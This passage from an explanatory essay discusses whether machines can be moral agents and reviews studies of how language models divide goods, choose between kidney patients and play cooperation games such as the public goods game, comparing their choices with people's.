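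In support, Véliz wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That claim is now outdated, because users of today's language models often change a model's answer by giving it an argument. Véliz could reply that the argument changes the model's output without mattering to the model, which brings the dispute back to step 3.

### Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness

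In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) rejects step 3. Semler imagines a team trying to build a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs but no experiences. The robot would need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong, and Semler argues that it could do all four.

Intentional action requires beliefs and desires, but these often involve no feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. The concept of pain is harder, because the robot would never know how pain feels. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

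Semler illustrates responding to reasons with the example of dividing money between two people. The person dividing it should be able to change the division after learning what each would use the money for, or that one had stolen from the other. A robot could do this if it treated such facts as reasons and adjusted its decision to them.

Semler argues that understanding doesn't depend on experience either, because people understand harms they haven't suffered. A person who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that someone else is one. People can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

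Véliz can answer that all these people have felt some pain. Semler concedes that no existing being shows moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument doesn't settle the question. But Véliz's supporters now have to explain how a little experience of pain helps someone understand a life as different from their own as a refugee's, and why extensive knowledge about pain could not do the same.

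Véliz's criterion also has a practical drawback. Barrow (2022) objects in *Moral Zombies* that nobody can observe sentience from outside, so people could be wrong about which systems are responsible. Researchers can at least test whether a system applies moral concepts correctly to unfamiliar cases. On Semler's account, cash machines and simple chatbots don't meet this standard and so are not moral agents, and Semler expects machines that do meet it to be difficult to develop.

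### Whether correct outputs are enough

A patient who needs a kidney may not care whether the decider is a moral agent. Suppose a program and an experienced transplant committee agree on all 1,000 past cases that a clinic uses to compare them. The next patient would gain eight years of life from a transplant but spend them in severe pain that no drug relieves. The program has no data on pain and puts him first because of the eight years. A doctor who knows what pain is like would probably ask him whether he wanted the operation.

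The mistake supports Véliz's worry about proxies, but it doesn't show that the program needed to feel pain. The program needed to recognise that pain could change what eight years are worth to this patient, and then to ask him. A system with the knowledge Semler describes could do that, and the clinic can test whether a particular system does. The Arkansas formula, which recorded no foot problems for a man who was missing a foot, lacked ordinary knowledge more than sympathy. Feeling helps people notice what matters in a case, and the evidence from brain damage suggests that it shapes their judgements. A method that detected the same things as reliably without feeling would serve the patient equally well.

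Somebody still has to be able to tell whether the outputs are correct. The clinic tested the program against the committee's judgement. If it then dismissed the committee, it might have nobody left who could recognise the program's next mistake. So even a manager who cares only about outputs has a reason to keep involving people who understand harm, though perhaps not in every case.

Correct outputs aren't enough to earn praise. A coin that happens to pick the right patient deserves no credit, and Véliz could be right that an algorithm deserves none either, however well it allocates kidneys. But that alone doesn't show that a hospital shouldn't use the algorithm. Semler similarly argues that anyone who opposes robot judges has to explain why passing sentence requires a conscious judge.

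### Susienka on decisions that people owe one another

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that handing some decisions to AI degrades human dignity even if the machine reaches the same answers as human experts. She is concerned with high-stakes decisions by people who have special duties to those affected, such as a doctor's to her patients or a judge's to a defendant. The doctor or judge owes them what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is due to anyone simply as a person. To show this respect, somebody has to endorse the decision for the particular patient or defendant, knowing what it will do to that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

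An AI system can calculate that Boris should not get the kidney. On Susienka's view, it can't face what this means for him, partly because it doesn't share his vulnerability. A clerk who only reads out the result doesn't face this either. Susienka adds that a prediction based on many other people is not a judgement about Boris.

She thinks the people who hand over decisions lose something too. A judge who has to impose a punishment has reason to keep asking whether the law is just. Citizens who leave such questions to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society.

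Susienka doesn't think having a person check the machine is enough, because supervisors come under pressure to accept its answers. The hospital doctors corrected little of the care-management program's bias, which is some evidence for this. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should decide which ones.

But a biased official may show less respect than an impartial machine. Suppose an official discounts Boris's claim because of his accent. The official meets him, announces the decision in person and may even feel how serious it is, but hasn't treated him as an equal. A program that counts Boris's years of waiting like anyone else's at least treats him as an equal. Susienka considers the objection that giving everyone an AI judge would treat people as moral equals, and answers that being treated the same is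 different from being recognised by another human being. That is true, but the biased official doesn't recognise Boris as an equal either. She also accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and she would not stop them from having one.

Her argument is most persuasive when the alternative to the machine is a fair official with enough time. That doesn't describe the South African grant, for which the agency checks millions of people every month. Her complaint about statistics also applies to human doctors, since a doctor who tells Boris that nine in ten such operations succeed is relying on other patients' records. The doctor can also check whether the figures fit his case and take responsibility for applying them. A hospital could leave those tasks to the doctor and use a program for the rest, provided she had the time and authority to disagree with it.

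### Three objections that people run together

Weizenbaum's case against computers combined three objections. He thought they lacked wisdom and so would judge worse than people. He also thought they calculated instead of choosing, which suggests they don't judge at all. And he thought they should never make some decisions, which means they have no standing to judge. McCarthy's points about wrong assumptions and medical trials answer only the first objection.

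A machine might give better answers than people without judging. A pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic, but it gets more sums right than most people. So even if Véliz is right about algorithms, a hospital that used one might make fewer mistakes.

Good judgement doesn't give someone the standing to decide either. A visiting surgeon might judge Boris's case better than anyone at the clinic, but she couldn't decide it, because the clinic has given her no authority and she isn't his doctor. A legislature could give a program legal authority to allocate kidneys, as public bodies already authorise the points rules. That wouldn't satisfy Susienka, who doubts that people should hand such decisions even to a machine that could bear their moral weight, because the machine would lack the obligations people have to one another.

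The remedy depends on which objection is correct. If the computer that refused Boris a kidney judged his case badly, his family needs a better program or an appeal. If it didn't judge at all, they should take their complaint to the people who chose its objective. If it had no standing to judge, they are entitled to a decision from a person, even if they know the answer will be the same.

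## How language models allocate between other people

Unlike the clinic's computer, a language model has no written objective for choosing between Ana and Boris, so researchers study its choices by giving it cases. In several studies, Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna, computer scientists at Pennsylvania State University, gave language models cases that people had already answered and compared the results.

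### Dividing goods that people value differently

Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a lamp, a radio and a clock. Ana values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Nobody can cut the items up, but an item can go to neither of them. Different ideas of fairness then favour different divisions:

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | What the division achieves |
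|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Radio | 45 | 40 | No envy |
| Clock | Lamp | 35 | 35 | Equal benefit |
| Lamp | Radio and clock | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Lamp and clock | Radio | 80 | 40 | Largest total |

These numbers come from an example in Hosseini and Khanna's *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025). For their main comparison, they took ten similar problems, each with three to six items, from a 2007 experiment by the economists Herreiner and Puppe. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times per problem.

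People chose divisions that benefited everyone equally much more often than the models did. In one problem, only one division made everyone equally well off. It was the most common human answer, at 32.6%, but GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. The models more often gave envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers another person's share. They rarely chose a maximin division unless it was also envy-free.

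Across all ten problems, people most often chose divisions that had exactly equal benefits but met none of the researchers' other criteria. Llama most often chose the division with the largest total benefit. GPT-4o and Claude most often chose divisions that were Pareto efficient but met none of the fairness criteria, and Gemini most often chose envy-free divisions.

The difference was larger when the problem included money. In one case, there were 5 units of money to give away, and three people could each receive a different item, worth 45 to the first person, 40 to the second and 45 to the third. Giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of human respondents did this. GPT-4o did it 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and Claude and Llama never. This division isn't envy-free, because the third person would value the first person's item at 50. Giving the third person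 the money removes the envy but leaves benefits of 45, 40 and 50. Only 12.7% of human respondents preferred that.

The models did not always maximise the total, however. In two problems, all four threw away an item that nobody valued much, because giving it to anyone would have caused envy. People often did the same.

GPT-4o and Claude also changed their answers when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a list of four or five divisions and asked them to pick the fairest. GPT-4o then chose the equal-benefit division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the one with the largest total.

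One explanation is that GPT-4o and Claude favoured equal benefit but could not find the divisions that achieve it. In their written explanations, the models often gave out items one at a time to whoever valued each most. This method tends to produce a large total and sometimes avoids envy, but it rarely makes benefits equal. The models also made errors in comparing numbers, and their answers changed with the order of the items. When the researchers told GPT-4o to care about minimising inequality, only about 17% of its answers minimised it. A model can therefore produce a large total by using a crude method, even if it does not prefer large totals. All four models date from 2024, and newer models may be much better at finding the division they consider fairest.

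Newer models still favour envy-free divisions more strongly than people do. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6-Terra on questions that 150 people had answered about sharing ten items among four people. Models were more likely than people to accept envy-free shares and less likely to accept shares that met only weaker standards. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were no closer to people's answers. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. The participants were judging their own shares, so the results are only a partial guide to how a model divides goods between other people.

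### Choosing between two kidney patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. They told the models that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who didn't receive the kidney would probably die within a year. They described each patient by age, number of dependent children and number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. In nine of the pairs, the patients differed in only one of these. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times and could see its earlier answers as it went.

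Most models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. People also tended to favour the patient with more dependents, as did GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models when nothing else differed, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. Reversing the order in which the patients were described changed Claude's usual choice in about a third of the pairs. Across the models, almost all such changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

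People's choices varied far more than any one model's answers. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models' rates of departing from their own most common answer ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Some of this difference is unsurprising, because 60 answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from 60 people. It would still matter if a health service used one model everywhere, because the same kind of patient would lose almost every time, like the applicants whose employers all follow one ranking.

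The models also combined considerations more rigidly than people did. In another test, 289 people and the models compared patients who were 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age first, but they would sometimes choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same absolute priority to lighter drinkers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked the factors strictly, but they put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers and age before drinking when they couldn't.

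Other cases used trade-offs that had divided people in earlier research. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after surgery, and less weight to time on the waiting list. In the models' choices, dependents or drinking habits often did not outweigh a difference in serious crimes, although people were willing to make that trade.

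When Dickerson and colleagues added "Flip a coin" as a third option to the 14 original pairs, people used it in nearly all of them, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose these either.

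### Holding patients responsible without acting on it

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) studied newer models and found almost the reverse. It examined whether models that blame a patient for an illness also give that patient lower priority. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. It compared their answers with people's answers from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

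In the first set of cases, Patient A and Patient B were alike except that B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, all of which can damage the kidneys. The clinic had given A the kidney for that reason. People and models then rated how far B was responsible, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Responsible for | People | All models | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
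| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models thus agreed with people about the habit, and the reasoning models also matched them on the other two questions.

In the second set of cases, people and models chose who should get the kidney. B had now given up the habit and was unlikely to relapse, and B's doctor expected B to recover as well as A and live as long. Among people, 67.6% chose A and 3.2% chose B, while the rest left it to chance. The models chose "Decide Randomly" in 82.6% of trials. They also agreed more strongly that deciding based on B's habit would be unfair, rating their agreement 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

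Two models were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people's answers, but it gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of trials, which hardly any people did.

The near-perfect agreement on responsibility comes from the first set of cases and the random choices come from the second, so these results alone don't show a conflict within the same set of answers. The second set also varied whether B could have known that the habit was dangerous, which affected the models' answers much more than people's. When B had known the risk, the models rated B's responsibility for the habit at 6.4 out of 7, above people's average of about 6, but still chose A in only 24% of those trials. When B had no easy way of knowing, the rating dropped to 3.9 and the share choosing A to 7.5%. Blame therefore influenced the models' choices a little,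 but far less than people's.

Extended reasoning did not close the gap. In the seven models that could run with or without it, reasoning raised ratings of B's responsibility for the organ failure and for missing the kidney, but it also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of that increase came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from choosing A in 33% of trials to 2%, and GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 59% to 46%. The other five models chose A in at most 5% of trials with or without reasoning.

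Hosseini and colleagues also examined the reasons five configurations gave. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, its explanation acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment. This suggests that the models had not simply overlooked B's habit. But the researchers sorted most of the explanations by keyword, and for the two GPT configurations they did not have the models' internal reasoning, only explanations written for the reader, which may leave out what produced the choice.

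### Why the two kidney studies disagree about chance

Both studies gave models two patients, one kidney and the option of leaving the decision to chance, but they differed in several ways:

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
| Differences between patients | Age, dependents and drinking | One harmful habit |
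| Prospects after surgery | Operation almost always succeeds | Same recovery and life expectancy |
| Chance option | "Flip a coin" | "Decide Randomly" |
| Other questions in the prompt | None | Four, including one about fairness |
| How often models chose chance | Rarely | 82.6% of trials |

The wording of the third option explains little of how often the models chose it. When Hosseini and colleagues repeated their test on five models, the models chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of the trials that offered it, "flip a coin" in 73.5% and "decline to choose" in 59.1%. A person might toss a coin because they can't decide, or because they think equal chances are fair. The lower figure for declining suggests that the second reason influenced the models' answers, though they avoided choosing a patient in most trials under all three wordings.

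Hosseini and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the patients differed. In the earlier study, models could use differences in age and family that many people consider relevant, but in their own study the patients differed only in a past habit. That can't be the whole explanation, because three of the earlier study's 14 pairs differed only in drinking, and the older models usually gave the kidney to the lighter drinker in those pairs too.

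The statement about B's prospects could account for the difference. A model told only that one patient has two drinks a day might predict a shorter life for that patient and choose the other for that reason, rather than because of blame. The later study removed that reason by making the patients' prospects equal. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices about hip replacements fit this explanation. Without extended reasoning, it chose at random in every smoking case about a kidney or a lung cancer treatment, but it chose the non-smoker 85% of the time when the patients needed a hip replacement and the case described smoking as a cause of infections after surgery. However, few other models changed in this way, and neither study tested the same pair of patients with and without equal prospects.

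A model's earlier answers also affect its later ones. When the older models could not see their previous choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro tossed the coin every time in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. When the newer models answered each question separately, their share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Removing the history therefore brought the two studies' results closer together. Perhaps a model tends to repeat what it has just done, whether that was choosing patients or leaving the decision to chance. But asking the questions separately also removed the question about fairness from the prompt, and that question could have encouraged random choices. The researchers did not test the effect of each change on its own.

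*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-5.2, how strongly each would recommend two patients for treatment. They then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds, such as that one had a lower income, and asked again. Whether the model could see its first answer changed the effect of the added sentence in 16 of 32 comparisons, though not always in the same direction. The study had no coin toss, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

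The models may also have changed. Only Llama 3.3 70B took part in both kidney studies, and its answers depended more on the wording of the third option than the other four models' answers did in that test. Neither study tested the newer models on the original 14 pairs, or the rest of the older models on the cases with equal prospects. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to give old and new models the same pair of patients, then change the statement about prospects, the fairness question and the history one at a time.

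### Whether these models put total benefit first

If B will recover as well as A and live as long, a system that only maximised years of life would have no preference between A, B and a random choice, as in the case of Clara and Omar. The random answers are compatible with maximising benefit, but a model that gave them wasn't sacrificing fairness to produce more benefit. People disagreed with the models because most people thought A's better habits should count. The models mostly refused to choose based on what A or B deserved, and described doing so as unfair.

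If Ana had looked after her kidneys and Boris had not, her family might object that the model gave her no credit for it. This differs from the usual complaint about cold calculation. People disagree about whether she deserves any credit, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that people's answers were right. A clinic that wanted its model to answer as most people do would have to make it more willing to penalise patients for their past.

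The evidence from older models is less favourable. They gave extra weight to years of life gained, and they consistently counted heavy drinking and serious crimes against patients. A criminal record does little to predict how long a kidney will last, so counting it looks more like a judgement of desert than a calculation of benefit. Hosseini and Khanna also found that their four models kept maximising total benefit under various instructions that did not explicitly ask for fairness. So language models are not always indifferent to fairness, and they do not always refuse to consider desert.

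*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5, 208 medical cases. Each case had two defensible options that promoted different values, such as the patient's welfare, the patient's right to decide or justice towards other patients. When justice was one of the two values, the models chose it between 57% and 70% of the time, more often than any other value. They usually favoured distributing resources equally over prioritising those in greatest need.

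That is weaker evidence against a benefit-maximising model than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues also used the label "equal distribution" for concerns that a very expensive treatment would take a disproportionate part of a limited budget. A hospital that wanted the largest total benefit could also refuse such a treatment and spend the money on patients it could help more cheaply. The study also had no human comparison, so it can't show whether doctors or the public would have chosen differently.

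The choices also varied with who was making the decision. The odds that the GPT models chose the patient's right to decide were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Because Zhao and colleagues compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case, other differences between the cases may explain part of this. Cases about justice, for example, almost always involved a committee.

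## How language models act when their own share is at stake

A model that chooses between two kidney patients gains nothing from either choice. Researchers have also had models play games in which they can keep points or give them up for others. Much of this work is based on the public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation between people.

### The public goods game

Suppose Ana, Ben, Clara and Omar each have 100 points. Each of them either keeps the points or puts them all into a shared pot, without knowing what the others will do. The organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally between all four, including anyone who put nothing in. Ana's result depends on her own choice and on how many of the others contribute:

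| Others who contribute | Ana contributes | Ana keeps her points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Ana always ends up with 50 more points if she keeps hers, because she gets back only half of what she contributes. But her contribution also gives 50 points to each of the other three, so the group gains 100. If everyone keeps their points, they each end up with 100 instead of the 200 they would have had if everyone had contributed. Economists use the term "free-rider" for a player who shares in the pot without contributing. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Gauthier's example of a deal that each side does better by breaking.

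Which choice is instrumentally rational depends on whether Ana wants the most points for herself or for the group.

### Models with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave this game to four pairs of models. The two models in each pair came from the same developer, but only one reasoned at length before answering. Each model played a single round 100 times. In a separate test, each model divided 100 points between itself and a partner however it liked.

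| Models (without and with reasoning) | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning | Gave to partner without reasoning | Gave to partner with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 49% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 41% | 32% |

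In every pair, the reasoning model gave less, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed almost every time with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points even without reasoning. Only the Claude pair compares a model with itself. The models in the other pairs may differ in their training as well as in how long they reason.

Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. When they told it to write out 15 steps before answering, it contributed in 33% of trials instead of 96%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and consider the outcomes reduced its contributions by 58%. These tests hold the model constant, but the request itself may have affected the answer, since asking a model to think again can suggest that its first answer was wrong.

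The "spontaneous giving" in the title refers to a 2012 study in which people who decided faster contributed more, although researchers still dispute what that result means. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people contributed an average of 37.7% of their money in such games. By that standard, GPT-4o's 96% is further from ordinary human behaviour than o1's 20%.

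In another test, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing in advance that the game would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups earned about 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. These totals seem to count only what a group gained by contributing, because four players who always contribute gain 400 points a round, or 4,000 in all. When two copies of each model played together, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on, and the group's contribution rate fell below 50%. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

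Reasoning had a less consistent effect on whether models punished selfish players. In one game, a model saw one player take points from another and could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

### Joining a group that can punish free-riders

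People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute, at some loss to themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each receiving 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Before contributing, each player joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one. The other group allowed no punishments or rewards.

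The figures for people come from a 2006 experiment on which the researchers based their design:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or fewer | Joined the group with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
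| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than the other models. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. Its high reasoning setting and o1-preview were each run only once, so those two results could be due to chance.

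The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished more often than they rewarded, by about five to three, while every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each player to justify its choices. In one round, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama 3.3 70B contributed all 20 tokens and wrote that this would raise its own payoff by increasing the project's earnings. But the organiser multiplied the pot by 1.6, so with all seven players in one group, each token returned only 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Llama also gave possible rewards from other players as a reason, and these could have made up the difference. Still, a model may contribute because it has misjudged the payoffs rather than because it gives weight to the group.

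### What newer models do

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025. Research on later models doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes a model selfish.

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. Across the ten games that measured cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Turning on extended reasoning barely changed the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without and 39.3% with) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% and 26.5%). DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% and 31.0%), whereas Li and Shirado found that DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more.

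Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. But cooperation also changed between generations of the same company's models. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

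The figures for the most advanced models are rough because each played each opponent only once per game. These models also played only against programs with fixed strategies, whereas the smaller models played one another too. But the difference in opponents can't explain the widest gap, which is between Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated 93% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano, which did so 2% of the time.

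de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against computer-controlled partners. The newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all use extended reasoning. They cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, while the older ones ranged from 43% for GPT-4o to 57% for Claude 3.5. The newer models adjusted strongly to their partners, cooperating 91% of the time with generous ones and 18% with exploitative ones.

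The researchers then changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always best for both the player and the partner. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older ones only about 60% of the time. Concern for others can't explain a refusal to cooperate in that game, so the older models seem to have understood the payoffs poorly. The two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning, and the newer models still did better at this game when the researchers reduced their reasoning.

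The largest differences among the newer models came in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated there and GPT-5.2 never did. Affonso similarly found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

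*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, on five classic games. One was a public goods game with the same rate of return as Li and Shirado's. The models' answers clustered around the most common human choices and missed much of the variety in people's behavior. The paper averages its results over all the games, so they don't show how much the newest models contribute to a shared pot.

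### Judging one's own share of a treasure

A model can also judge a division in which it is one of the recipients. In the study by Han and colleagues, each model played one of four pirates sharing ten items. In one question, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the model, and it received a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it, which was a proportional share because it was more than a quarter of the total. The model then said whether it found its share acceptable. In other versions, the model saw everyone's share and said whether it wanted to swap with another pirate.

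The models' agreement with people ranged from 55% to 67%. It was highest for very small and very large shares, on which people also agreed with one another. No model could have matched everyone, because people sometimes judged the same share differently.

People were much easier to satisfy. When shown only their own items, they accepted 80% of shares that were proportional or met a slightly weaker standard, compared with 33% for GPT-5.6-Terra. When shown everyone's items, people accepted 86% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra 19%. A model that accepted only envy-free divisions when negotiating for someone might turn down one the person would have accepted. Often no envy-free division of indivisible items exists, so holding out for one could leave everyone worse off.

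The offers to swap tested what a model would do for another pirate. Every model accepted swaps that left both pirates at least as well off more than 80% of the time, while people accepted them less than half the time. But most models never accepted a swap that helped the other pirate and left themselves worse off. A substantial share of people did, though some of them may have been careless rather than generous. Phi-4 and two Gemini models were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

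Han and colleagues studied the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the question strongly affected it. When the models saw only their own items and had to say whether their share was acceptable, they usually checked whether it came to a quarter of the total. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Changing the pirates to siblings or refugees, or describing the player as generous or selfish, had no consistent effect. So the models may have made almost no generous swaps partly because the question presented the decision as a trade.

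### Why a model would keep points it can't use

A person who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game loses real money. A language model has no use for points, so it has nothing at stake when it contributes or keeps them. Li and Shirado also didn't give the models a goal. They told each model that the preferable strategy was uncertain and asked it to choose, so the models had to supply their own goal.

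Reasoning models may have adopted the goal that textbooks assume rational players have, which is to earn as much as possible. The models' explanations fit this account. Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano used "equilibrium" three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which used "fairness" more than 20 times as often as GPT-5 Nano. Game theorists have also written at length about defecting only in the last round. If this account is right, keeping the points shows what a model has learned about games rather than a preference of its own. However, de Melo and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice.

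Li and Shirado suggest that generous answers come from training on human feedback, which rewards helpful and considerate behaviour. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this. It compares seven families of small open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In repeated public goods games where a contributed point returned half a point, as in Li and Shirado's game, the models contributed 57% of the time before this training. They contributed about 35% of the time after training on example answers, and further training on preferences or rewards left that rate almost unchanged.

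But the untrained versions contributed almost as often when the return was lower, so they may have been paying little attention to the payoffs rather than being generous. The instructions also told the models to aim for a high long-run payoff. The trained versions did worse at this, because groups that contributed less earned less.

If generosity or selfishness were a stable disposition, a model should show it in different experiments. Several models did not:

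| Model | Li and Shirado: one public goods game | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: share of tokens contributed | Affonso: cooperation across ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Not tested | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested | 94% | 20% |

These percentages measure somewhat different things, and repeated play and the threat of punishment give a player reasons to contribute that a single round does not. Even so, readers could reach opposite conclusions about Gemini or Llama depending on which of these studies they read. The number of earlier rounds a model sees can also affect how often it contributes. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always contributed when it saw no earlier rounds, but only about 70% of the time when it saw the last 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B always contributed in both conditions.

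Claude's cooperation in the last round is better evidence of a disposition, because two studies with different payoffs and opponents both found it. That disposition may be narrow, since Affonso found that models that cooperated more did not demand less when they bargained over how to split a sum. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences did not motivate them in other work, which is another reason not to infer a general character from a game.

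In all these games, the models played for themselves. A model that buys supplies or negotiates a contract for a company is handling the company's money and has a reason to seek a good result. If Ana asked a model to manage her 100 points, free-riding would earn her the most at the expense of the other three players. Contributing would help them but give away Ana's points. We would need to know what Ana had asked the model to do before calling either choice greedy or generous on its part.

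## How people judge allocation by machines

Boris's family might have accepted the clinic's decision if a doctor had made it. Researchers test for such reactions by changing only who makes a decision, or by letting people choose who will decide. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to rate or trust a decision less because an algorithm made it.

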